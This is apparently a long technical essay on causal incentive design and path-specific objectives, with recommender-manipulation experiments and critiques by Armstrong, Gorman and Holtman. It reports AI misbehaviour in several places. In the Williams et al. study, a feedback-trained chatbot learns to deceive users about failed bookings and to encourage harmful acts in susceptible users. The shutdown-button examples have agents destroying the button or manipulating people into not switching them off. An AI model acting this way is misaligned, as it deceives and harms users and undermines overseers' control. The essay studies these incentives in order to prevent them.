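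The delicate state still needs values, and these come from a reference action:

1. Choose a reference action, and assume that the agent will take its later actions by the policy it currently expects to follow.
2. Work out the values that the delicate state would have after the reference action.
3. For each candidate action, let the robust state respond to that action while the delicate state keeps the values from step 2, and compute the total reward U.
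4. Choose the action with the highest expected total.

If a is the candidate action and a_ref the reference action, the score is:

```
score(a) = E[U(a, Z(a_ref))]
```

This has the same form as R(1, W(0)) in the coding assistant's case. It equals the path-specific effect, as Pearl defines it, plus the expected reward of the reference action. That reward is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice. With the long way as the reference action, the table's scores of 1, 0 and 0 correspond to effects of 0, −1 and −1.

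An alternative is to penalise the agent for changing the delicate state. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, consider a recommender that is penalised whenever its users' preferences depart from what they would have been without it. This recommender would have an incentive to stop users from developing new interests. A path-specific objective creates no such incentive, because it ignores the agent's influence on preferences, whether that influence changes or preserves them.

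### Why the delicate state must also be stable

Farquhar and his co-authors list five reasons why a state might be subtle:

- People may have no agreed ranking of its values, or it may be unethical to write one into a program, as with political views.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may be unable to describe it reliably.
- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward. If the state is the program that computes the reward, an altered program may no longer punish the agent for altering it.
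- The law may forbid the reward. Trying to influence the market price of an asset, for instance, may count as market manipulation.
- The designers may want to keep roles separate, much as a legal system may ask judges to apply the law without regard to political consequences.

Leaving a subtle state out of the reward function doesn't protect that state. An agent rewarded only for the ice cream would still push people, because the person's position determines how soon the agent can reach the ice cream.

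Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to do harm. Suppose the long way led over a loose plank that tipped the person into the river. The agent would still take the long way, because the objective holds the person's position at its reference value and so scores that route at 1. The person would be no better off than with an ordinary agent.

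The paper compares a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling. Similarly, in computer security, making users type out a command before it deletes their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder, while a secret password helps against both. The path-specific objective is most useful where deliberate influence is the main danger and accidents rarely do damage.

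A single example of ordinary behaviour that harms a state is enough to show that the state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove stability. Farquhar and his co-authors suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think independently while others try to influence them in many directions. This hypothesis would fail if, for example, the articles that most interested people with a given outlook also tended to radicalise them, since a recommender could then radicalise its users just by choosing interesting articles.

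*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this kind, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would make him unhappy. Without the assistant, he would keep this ambition but never pursue it. An assistant that scores the future by the preferences he would have had without it will urge him to write, because a poet's life scores highly by those preferences. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. The assistant gains nothing from this change in his preferences, which is a side effect of giving him what he wanted.

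### Three ways to supply the missing values

The objective depends on what the delicate state would have done under the reference action, and the designers have to estimate this. Farquhar and his co-authors suggest three methods:

| Source of the values | What the designers supply | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | The course the delicate state would take if the agent followed a safe policy | Enough about the whole system to simulate it under that policy |
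| Rule for drift | A rule for how the delicate state changes from one step to the next | How it usually changes without interference |
| Frozen state | Its current or initial value, held constant | That value, and that it would change little anyway |

They consider the trusted policy the most principled option and regard the other two as heuristics. Suppose the person blocking the path is tying a shoelace and will walk on in a minute, and the agent can wait. If the state is frozen, the objective treats the path as permanently blocked, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. Under a rule that people usually move on within a minute, the agent waits and earns 10. But if the person has sat down to read a book, the same rule makes the agent wait for nothing. A detailed enough simulation would distinguish the two situations.

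A less obvious problem with a trusted policy is that it may itself influence the delicate state. If the policy would ask the person to step aside, the objective scores the short way as though the person had already moved. The agent gets no reward for asking, so it may take the short way without asking and find the person still there.

Whatever the method, the supplied values must not depend, even indirectly, on the agent's choice of action. If they followed the agent's actual behaviour, the objective would become the ordinary one again and the incentive to push would return. The values must also not depend on the policy the agent is currently learning, because then the standard proofs that learning converges would no longer apply.

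Freezing a person's preferences can also preserve an earlier harm. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would want to see them all the time. If designers record his preferences before this happens, a system optimising the frozen objective never shows him any. If they record his preferences afterwards, the system always shows him conspiracy theories, and if he somehow recovered, it would favour drawing him back in. Recording his preferences again later may not help, since by then he may ask for more conspiracy theories.

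### Computing the effect in a simulator

For a single step, experiments can identify the path-specific effect if the noise terms are independent. They cannot identify it over multiple steps, because the robust state becomes a recanting witness. Suppose the agent's first move takes it onto a narrow bridge. Its position there, S1, affects how soon it reaches the ice cream and whether it knocks the person into the river at the next step. The objective uses the agent's actual position to determine the arrival time, but its position under the reference action to determine what happens to the person.

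A simulator avoids the problem because its designers know every function and can use the same random numbers twice:

```
run 1: take the reference action and record Z1, Z2, ...
run 2: repeat with the same random numbers, but take the candidate
       action and overwrite Z at every step with the recorded value
score: the total reward in run 2
```

In the ice-cream example, the first run records that the person stays on the path. In the second run, the agent pushes the person and the simulator puts them back, so the short way remains blocked. Resetting the person like this is possible only in a simulation.

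The result is exact for the simulator but may not be for the world. If the designers built the simulator from experimental data, another simulator could reproduce all the same experiments and give a different path-specific effect. Farquhar and his co-authors accept that their estimates will sometimes be inaccurate, but point out that removing the incentive does not depend on accuracy. As long as the supplied values do not respond to the agent's action, the agent gains nothing in training by influencing the delicate state. Wrong values lead it to plan for the wrong circumstances, so it might wait for somebody who is not going to move.

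### Earlier proposals as special cases

Several earlier methods fit this pattern, although their inventors described them in other terms. They differ in what they treat as delicate and in how they supply its values:

| Earlier method | Delicate state | Source of its values |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual reward functions | The reward function | A trusted policy |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The reward function | Frozen at its current value |
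| A frozen model of a user's preferences | The user's preferences | Frozen when the designers learn the model |
| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that produces the reward | The agent's own policy, with a separately drawn action |

In decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, the agent takes one action and receives feedback on another. The same year, Krueger and colleagues proposed moving agents between environments at every step, which comes close to using a trusted policy. But each agent eventually returns to an environment it has influenced, so the scheme weakens the incentive without removing it.

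Each of these methods removes an incentive to influence some part of the world. Treating them as one family shows that each is safe only if that part is stable, an assumption the earlier papers had not acknowledged. In the general version, delicate state may also affect the robust state directly, as a person standing on a path does, whereas the work on reward tampering often assumed that the reward function affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions.

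The closest forerunner is a proposal by Jessica Taylor, who credits the original idea to Chris Olah. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) describes an agent that can make paperclips and has a shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If the button is pressed, the agent gets 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button itself and then shutting down, and 0 for anything else.

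| Action | Is the button pressed? | Actual utility | Utility with the button held unpressed | Utility with the button held pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button and shut down | Yes | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Make ten paperclips, which leads to shutdown | Yes | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make nine paperclips | No | 9 | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button. Taylor's agent ignores its effect on the button, but the button's state still comes from its own behaviour. Let d be the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. To evaluate alternative probabilities d′, one draws an action from d to determine the button and another from d′ to determine everything else:

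```
v_d(d′) = E[U], with the button responding to an action from d
                and everything else responding to an action from d′
```

The choice d is optimal if no d′ does better against it. No single action is optimal. If the agent always shut down at once, the button would stay unpressed, and making ten paperclips would score 10. The only optimal choice is to pick between shutting down at once and making ten paperclips with equal probability. The button is then pressed half the time, and each action scores 5. Yet the actual utility of both actions is 0, so the agent's score is a poor measure of how well it does.

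A reference action chosen in advance removes this circularity. If that action is to shut down at once, the button counts as unpressed, so the agent makes ten paperclips and has no reason to destroy the button.

A comment under Taylor's post raises another problem. Suppose somebody will press the button only if a coin lands heads, and the agent sees the coin. The agent gets, say, 2 for making a paperclip if the button is pressed and 1 for making a staple if it is not. Matching the product to the coin would earn 1.5 on average. But the formula determines the button's state independently of the coin toss, so the agent always makes paperclips and averages 1. Pearl's nested counterfactual handles this case correctly because it uses the same noise for the reference action as for the actual one. If the coin landed tails, the button would stay unpressed under the reference action too.

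### Losing helpful influence

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call Taylor's approach causal indifference and apply it to keeping agents under human control. One example is a chatbot that maximises the time a person spends talking to it. It might manipulate the person into not switching it off, or open a new window after being told to stop. Treating the instruction to stop as delicate removes the agent's incentive to influence it. The agent also has reason to prepare for being told either to stop or to continue, which is an advantage over an older method that gives the agent extra reward to make up for shutting down. But the agent has no incentive to give the person the information they need to decide well.

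The objective cannot distinguish informing a person from manipulating them. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested the consequences in two small games.

In the first, an agent is strong 90 per cent of the time and weak otherwise, and it chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees only this choice and attacks if the agent retreats. The agent gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). Always defending earns 2.9 on average, because a weak agent then looks strong and avoids an attack, while acting honestly earns 2.8. When Sahbane and his co-authors removed the arrow from the agent's choice to the opponent's, the agent learned the honest policy.

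In the second game, the agent sees a number and sends a signal to a partner, who tries to guess the number. The signal affects the agent's reward only through that guess. A correct guess usually gives the highest reward, but one time in ten a particular wrong guess gives a higher one. Cutting the arrow leaves the agent with no way to affect its reward, so all policies score the same and the agent learns neither honest nor dishonest signalling.

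Sahbane and colleagues compared this with shielding, which checks each new policy for deception during training and rejects it if it deceives. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. However, it requires a formal definition of deception and a safe policy to start from, and their check examined every possible situation, which may be impractical outside small games. A designer who can define the bad kind of influence may do better by prohibiting it directly. The path-specific objective is for cases where nobody can define it, but it also stops rewarding teaching and honest persuasion.

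### What people still have to decide

Designers first have to draw the graph, which means deciding what the variables are. If they leave out a route by which the agent can affect its reward, the agent may still have an incentive to use it. For example, the coding assistant's designers might treat the rater's trust as delicate and cut the arrow into it. But if long reports also tire raters, who then check less code, the assistant would still have an incentive to write long reports.

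The designers also need to observe the delicate state, at least in part. A person's position is easy to see, but beliefs and preferences are not, and asking about them can change them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. In one classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when the description gave its survival rate than when it gave the equivalent death rate. A frozen state based on such answers would depend partly on how the designers worded the questions.

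Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as delicate. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, which can conflict within one person. A smoker may crave cigarettes and also want to stop craving them. If the designers of a health assistant treated the craving as delicate, the assistant would get no credit for reducing it, even though many people would consider that its purpose.

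The mathematics cannot settle this. Carroll and colleagues note that Bob's case would look different if the same model came with a different story. The same numbers could describe a person who dislikes exercise at first and comes to value it. Many people would then want the agent to have the influence that seemed objectionable when the subject was conspiracy theories.

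## A recommender and its users' tastes: testing the method

A recommender can earn clicks by finding articles its users like, or by making their tastes narrower and easier to predict. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the path-specific objective could remove the second incentive while leaving the first. They used a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), in which every recommendation changes the users who receive it.

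### The simulated users

The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which determines how often its members visit, and a level of interest in each article type. At every step, the recommender sees which types of user have arrived and chooses an article for each. The chance of a click equals the user's interest in that type of article, and each click earns the recommender a reward of 1.

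Recommendations change the users in two ways:

- A click raises the loyalty of that user type by 0.03, so its members visit more often.
- Showing an article raises interest in its type by 0.003, whether or not anyone clicks. The simulation then rescales the user type's interests so that their squares add up to 1, which slightly lowers the others.

Write A_t for the recommendations, G_t for the loyalties, X_t for the users who visit, Z_t for the preferences and R_t for the reward. The first recommendations can then affect later rewards by two kinds of route:

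```
through loyalty:      A0 → G1 → X1 → R1
through preferences:  A0 → Z1 → R1
```

Farquhar and his co-authors treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust. They reasoned that a recommender may fairly win loyalty through good service but should not try to influence what people like.

Under these rules, the recommender can get more clicks by repeatedly showing the same type of article. A user type equally interested in all ten article types clicks on each with probability 0.32. After the recommender has shown cookery articles a hundred times, the probability is 0.56 for cookery and 0.28 for each of the other types.

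### Where the incentive comes from

Each recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. This training doesn't account for how an article will affect tastes later, so it creates no incentive to change them. A second process, population-based training, does create that incentive. Twenty recommenders run side by side, each with its own copy of the users, and every ten steps copies of the best-scoring recommenders replace the worst. A recommender that happens to have made its users predictable scores well, so its behavior spreads through the population.

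Krueger and colleagues found that copying made the recommenders more accurate, but also made users' interests change faster and further. Higher accuracy did not fully explain this. Among recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy, those trained with copying changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The mix of visitors also changed, and a single user type usually dominated after a few hundred steps.

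### Scoring with preferences the recommender did not influence

Farquhar and his co-authors left the networks' own learning alone and changed the score that decides which ones to copy. The new score replaces the users' actual preferences with substitutes, which come from one of the three sources described in the previous section:

| Source | Preferences used in the score |
|---|---|
| Trusted policy | Those that users would have if a recommender chose articles at random |
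| Rule for drift | Those that result if each user type's favourite becomes slightly more favoured at every step |
| Frozen state | Those that users had at the start |

Suppose two recommenders are showing cookery articles to users of the type described above. The first has shown these users cookery a hundred times, while the second has spread a hundred recommendations evenly over all ten types. If they are scored on users' actual preferences, the first gets 0.56 clicks per article and the second gets 0.32, so training favours the first. If preferences are frozen at the start, both score 0.32, so the first gains nothing from having narrowed its users' tastes.

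The experiment ran for 2,000 steps and used 100 random seeds. All three versions of the path-specific objective reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the trusted policy version reduced it slightly more. Accuracy was about the same as in ordinary training, and the extra computation increased training time by less than 15 per cent. Loyalty drifted as much as before, as the designers intended.

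Preferences still drifted under every version, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. Under the rules, showing all ten types equally often gradually evens out a user's interests, so someone with one strong favourite loses it. An accurate recommender causes more drift, even if training gives it no credit for changing users' tastes, because it keeps showing people what they already like. These preferences are not stable in the sense used in the previous section.

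Farquhar and his co-authors could not say how much harm the remaining drift did, because they had no view about which preferences the users should have. The test conditions were also ideal for the method. The designers had written the users' behaviour, so they knew the causal graph, could observe every preference and could calculate what each would have been under another recommender. Krueger and colleagues called their simulation an extremely crude representation of reality. The experiment confirms that the objective weakens the pressure to change tastes when its assumptions hold, but it provides no evidence that they hold for real readers.

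### Moving recommenders between audiences

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner works to change its users, the benefit then goes to whichever learner gets those users next.

They first tried this on a simple game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. They wanted an agent that considered only the present, which would never cooperate. Simple learners behaved this way, but large populations with copying often learned to cooperate. Context swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the level seen without copying, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some populations of ten.

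The method did not work in the recommender simulation. In the 2020 experiments, when training included copying, the method had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed. In the 2022 experiments, it slowed the drift in users' preferences at first but increased it by the end.

The twenty audiences start out identical but their tastes diverge, so a recommender that keeps moving between them has to learn from increasingly different people. This slows its learning, and while it predicts poorly it does less to reinforce anyone's favourites. But training on varied audiences also acts as regularisation, which makes the network less likely to fit the quirks of any one audience. The recommenders eventually became more accurate, showed people their favourites more often and so strengthened those favourites.

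### Estimating changes in preferences from records

A company cannot look up its users' preferences as the designers of a simulation can, but it has records of what it showed people and what they chose. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed using these records to predict, before a new recommender is deployed, how it would change users' preferences.

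The method trains a model to estimate a user's current preferences from past choices. The model then simulates the user's next choice under the new recommender, adds that choice to the record and repeats the process. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, but not a description of how preferences change.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose choices were more predictable in some regions of taste than in others. They also trained a recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences. Its objective was the sum of the chosen items' values under three sets of preferences, which are the rows of this table. The other two recommenders maximised only the value in the first row, one for the next step and the other over the long term.

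| Value of the chosen items according to | Next step only | Long term | Long term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preferences users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The preferences they would have had under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender satisfied the preferences it had helped to create, but its choices had slightly negative value by the users' original standards. The penalty reversed this but reduced ordinary engagement by about 30 per cent. Training rewarded the penalised recommender for all three rows, so its success on the last two shows that the penalty worked, but not that the users were better off.

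These results come from a recommender trained directly on the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained and evaluated recommenders with the model learned from records, the penalised recommender still scored higher than the ordinary one. But the model overestimated the total over the three rows for the ordinary recommender, the more manipulative of the two, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

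The penalty resembles a path-specific objective because it values items by users' initial preferences and by the preferences they would have under a random policy. But users still choose items according to their actual preferences, so the recommender has an incentive to stop those preferences from changing, as is usual with a penalty. Farquhar's score avoids this by also using the substitute preferences to determine the clicks.

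In the table, the recommender that considers only the next step shifts preferences less than the long-term one. But making a recommender short-sighted can help or hurt, as Carroll and colleagues showed in their 2024 paper on changing preferences. It helps in their example of Bob, where the first conspiracy video scores −100 and later ones score 100 each, so converting him raises the total score only if the system plans more than two steps ahead. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the recommender less later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

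The same paper compared eight objectives for an agent serving people whose preferences change, and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. One of the most cautious allows a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rules out every policy except doing nothing.

### Chatbots that learn from their users' ratings

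A chatbot trained on its users' ratings has similar incentives. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied them by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, using about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings:

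| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice about a risky choice | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

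The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared when few users rewarded it. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and the prompts contained hints about each user's character, such as dependence on the therapist. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to that 2 per cent and appropriate advice to everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's.

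Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned a subtler deception, talking users out of booking.

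They did not test a path-specific objective, but the causal graph suggests where one could help. In the advice setting, part of the chatbot's influence runs through the user's decision:

```
reply → user takes the risk → later rating
```

If the designers treated the decision as delicate, the chatbot would get no credit for this route. In the therapy setting, however, the user wants to do something harmful before the conversation starts, so freezing that preference would still reward the chatbot for encouraging the act. The objective removes the incentive to change people but not the incentive to exploit weaknesses they already have.

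It is not known how often real users would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues admit that some of their simulated feedback is unrealistic, particularly in the advice setting, but they argue that a small minority of susceptible users may be enough to produce the behaviour. The 2 per cent result supports this for chatbots that can recognise those users.

### Changing the feeds of real people

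Two recent field experiments on the social network X are relevant to the suggestion by Farquhar and his co-authors that political opinions may be fairly stable.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that reordered the feeds of American users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. The experiment lasted ten days, with the changes in place for the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it.

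Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). According to the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), seeing fewer hostile posts made these feelings 2.11 degrees warmer than in the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers estimate that each shift equals about three years of change in American attitudes. Both intervals come close to zero. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so the results don't show whether the change lasted.

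The reordering had no statistically significant effect on time spent on X or on how often people liked or shared posts, although a larger study might detect a small effect. This matters for the path-specific objective because, if engagement is much the same whichever way users' feelings shift, a recommender that maximises engagement has little incentive to change those feelings. It could still make people more hostile as a side effect of how it ranks posts.

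The second experiment lasted longer and measured political opinions. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users in 2023 to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. The sample had 4,965 people, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and made their opinions more conservative. These changes were mainly in views on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

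This asymmetry may help explain why experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no political effect from switching the algorithm off. Those experiments could not show whether earlier exposure had already shaped people's views. One likely reason the effect lasted on X is that the algorithm led people to follow more conservative activists, as Nature Asia reports. Those accounts would stay in people's feeds after the algorithm was switched off.

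Neither experiment shows that the changes were harmful, and neither can separate the effects X's algorithm has because they increase its reward from those it has by accident. But both found that ordinary changes to a feed can shift political attitudes within weeks, which weakens the case for treating those attitudes as stable. The second also makes it harder to supply the missing values in a path-specific objective. Designers could fix opinions at their current values or estimate them by switching the algorithm off, but the algorithm might already have changed those opinions.

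## A game seller and its players: influence that remains without an incentive

The experiments on X could not separate the changes in opinion that increased the algorithm's reward from those it caused by accident. A path-specific objective depends on this distinction, because it stops rewarding deliberate influence but does nothing about accidental influence. *Counterfactual control incentives*, by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, argues that the distinction may make no difference to what a system does. If two effects of an action always occur together, a system that gets no reward for one of them may behave exactly as it did before.

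Their target is a correction that Carey, Langlois and colleagues proposed in 2020. It scores a recommender by the clicks its users would have given with their original opinions, which amounts to freezing the delicate state. Armstrong and Gorman apply it to a mobile game that sells weapons. A system chooses an opponent for each new player and earns a reward equal to what the player then spends. One tactic, for which they cite a patent, is to match newcomers with a more skilled player who has an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, decides that the weapon made the difference, and buys it. The choice of opponent affects the purchase through the newcomer's ranking of the weapons and in other ways:

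```
opponent → ranking → purchase
opponent → purchase
```

### Two swords

The game has a wooden spoon, a longsword and the Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword of Doom. The spoon is inferior. The two swords are equally good in a fight, and newcomers know this at the start, but the Sword of Doom has sound effects and lightning. Suppose the longsword costs 5 and the Sword of Doom costs 20.

The system can choose between two equally skilled opponents, one with each sword. Newcomers lose to either and learn that a sword is useful.

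| Winner's weapon | Newcomer's ranking afterwards | Actual purchase | Purchase with the original ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | The swords are equal | 5 | 5 |
| Sword of Doom | The Sword of Doom is better | 20 | 5 |

A system that maximises actual purchases chooses the opponent with the Sword of Doom. Under the corrected objective both opponents score 5, because a newcomer who still thought the swords equal would buy the cheaper one. This removes the incentive to mislead newcomers, as intended, but the system still has no reason to avoid misleading them. If it broke the tie by tossing a coin, half of them would still pay 20. Armstrong and Gorman acknowledge that corrections of this kind often permit bad policies and only remove part of the incentive to choose them.

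### A sword and a mace

Now replace the Sword of Doom with a Mace of Doom, which also costs 20 and is also exactly as good as the longsword. Fighting with a mace takes different skills, and newcomers start to learn them by watching the winner. The choice of opponent therefore changes what newcomers know as well as how they rank the weapons:

| Winner's weapon | Newcomer learns to use | Newcomer's ranking | Purchase |
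|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | A sword | Original | 5 |
| Mace of Doom | A mace | The mace is better | 20 |
| Mace of Doom | A mace | Original | Never observed |

Scoring the opponent with the mace under the corrected objective requires the last row. No match the system arranges can supply that row, because losing to the mace always changes both the knowledge and the ranking. This is a failure of positivity, as in a log with no plain reports on hard tasks.

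Two explanations fit all the matches the system sees. If the ranking determines the purchase, the missing figure is 5 and the correction works. If knowledge determines it, the figure is 20 and the system promotes the mace as it did before the correction.

A mixture of the two explanations also fits the data. Suppose the system predicts a purchase of 5, plus an amount a if the newcomer can use a mace, plus an amount b if the newcomer ranks the mace higher. Any a and b that add up to 15 fit. The corrected score for the mace opponent is 5 + a, so the system prefers that opponent whenever a is above zero. A fitting method that favours small coefficients would split the 15 equally, giving the mace opponent a score of 12.5 and the longsword opponent 5. The system would be indifferent between them only if the method attributed the whole 15 to the ranking, and nothing in the data favours that split.

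Armstrong and Gorman expect this to be the usual outcome. Whatever tends to accompany a manipulative action will also tend to accompany high revenue. Holding the ranking fixed may weaken that correlation, but there is no general reason to expect the correlation to disappear.

More data may not help, because the newcomers who supply the missing row are likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. This taste for looks is a hidden common cause of the ranking and the purchase. If one newcomer in a thousand is like this, and everyone else overrates the mace after losing to it, the system's estimate for the missing row comes entirely from artists. It will predict that all newcomers would pay 20 with their original ranking, when the other 999 might have paid 5.

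### What the first graph left out

The first graph did not include knowledge. The arrow from the opponent to the purchase represented every influence except the ranking, so the correction meant "replace the new ranking with the old one, everything else being equal". Armstrong and Gorman compare this with a partial derivative, which is meaningless until we know which other variables stay constant. In the mace example, the system must change a newcomer's opinion of maces but keep what the newcomer has just learned about them.

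Even with the first graph, which leaves out knowledge, the system still needs data on what newcomers would buy if they lost to the mace but kept their original ranking. With knowledge in the graph, the designers can see what to test. They could show an accurate comparison of the weapons to some newcomers, chosen at random, after they lose to the mace. If the comparison restores the original ranking and leaves the new skills intact, these newcomers' purchases provide the data for the missing row.

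If they buy the longsword, the system was wrong to attribute the sales to knowledge, and the designers can correct its predictions. But if they still pay 20 because they have learned to use a mace and cannot use a sword, the system was right. It gains nothing from the inflated ranking, so it has no instrumental control incentive over it, and the correction has done everything it was designed to do. However, the system still chooses the mace opponent, and newcomers who don't see the comparison still form a false belief about maces.

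Armstrong and Gorman suggest avoiding the difficulty by choosing a different kind of variable. In an earlier proposal by Armstrong, the agent plans as though a random future event will turn out in a particular way. Because the event is random and has not happened yet, it is independent of everything the agent does now, and nothing else can serve as a proxy for it. This could work for a shutdown signal that depends on a random device, but not for a newcomer's ranking, which depends on the match the system has just arranged.

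### A change of name

In a reply to the post, Everitt and his co-authors accepted the criticism that an agent may change a variable as a side effect even without an incentive to control it, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. They defended the narrower claim that influencing a variable can be one of the agent's subgoals only if the graph admits the incentive. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues renamed the concept from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect.

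Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than this, because a system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. The mace example supports him, since the system changes the ranking in every match, in the direction a manipulative seller would choose, whereas "side effect" suggests something occasional or haphazard. Carey and colleagues had given a related warning in 2020 that the absence of an incentive is meaningful in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for the one in question.

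### Redrawing the game

Koen Holtman, who had developed similar agent designs, redrew the game in comments under the post, adding two arrows. One runs between knowledge and ranking, because one influences the other, making them correlated. The second runs directly from the opponent to the purchase, because an opponent can affect sales in ways that involve neither knowledge nor ranking. For example, an opponent who is certain to win and then steals everything the newcomer owns will increase sales of replacements.

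Holtman then applies the correction to knowledge as well as ranking. This solves the mace problem, because both opponents now score 5. But the system also gets no credit for teaching newcomers to play, and it may score highest by matching them with thieves. The designers could discount theft too, and then each further effect they find in the direct arrow. Each correction weakens the system's ability to increase sales, and Holtman remarks that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to get the same result.

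For this reason he writes that such constructions "suppress" an incentive, not that they remove it. Cutting one path eliminates what he calls a direct incentive, but indirect incentives may remain along other paths. He also points out that one can always replace a path through a named variable with a single arrow, or expand an arrow into a path, without changing the model's predictions, so the number of variables to draw is a choice about the level of detail. A direct arrow to the utility may therefore include the influence that the designers hoped to exclude.

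### Five linked posts

In another of Holtman's examples, the correction does protect people. An agent chooses five posts for a website, each with a link to the next, and maximises the expected number of clicks. A reader who doesn't click leaves the site. Readers click on a link to a post about cats with probability 0.5 and on a link to a post about pandas with probability 0.4. But anyone who reads a panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every panda link from then on.

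```
five cat posts:                          0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ = 0.97
five panda posts:                        0.4 × 5 = 2.0
five panda posts, opinions unchanged:    0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ = 0.66
```

An ordinary agent chooses panda posts, which get 2.0 expected clicks. The corrected objective scores those posts as though readers' opinions never changed, which lowers their value to 0.66 clicks. An agent with this objective therefore chooses cat posts and gives up more than half the clicks it could have had.

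The protection depends on pandas starting out less popular than cats. If readers clicked on the first panda link with probability 0.6, the corrected score would be 1.38 for pandas and 0.97 for cats. The agent would show pandas and change the opinions of 60 per cent of its readers, just as an agent trying to change them would. Holtman adds that if every available post changes opinions, the agent will change them however the designers calculate its score.

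He also doubts that a real website could apply the correction accurately, because doing so requires a good model of each reader's original opinions. Companies usually have too few clicks from one person to build such a model, so they group similar users and pool the data. Pooling makes it hard to distinguish the opinions people had before seeing the posts from those they had afterwards. Carey and colleagues had suggested learning from a single post per user. Holtman agrees this would work in principle, but it would severely limit the training data and might make the recommendations much worse.

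### Impact incentives

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines a wider concept that includes side effects. To apply it, one chooses a baseline policy, a way of measuring the distance between two values of a variable X, and a threshold c. The agent has an impact incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, there is some setting of the noise such that:

```
distance(X under the optimal policy, X under the baseline policy) > c
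```

The definition is about whether an agent that does as well as possible will end up changing X, regardless of whether the change helps the agent.

As with instrumental control incentives, the graph shows where an impact incentive is possible. If D is the decision and U is a utility node, the two criteria are:

```
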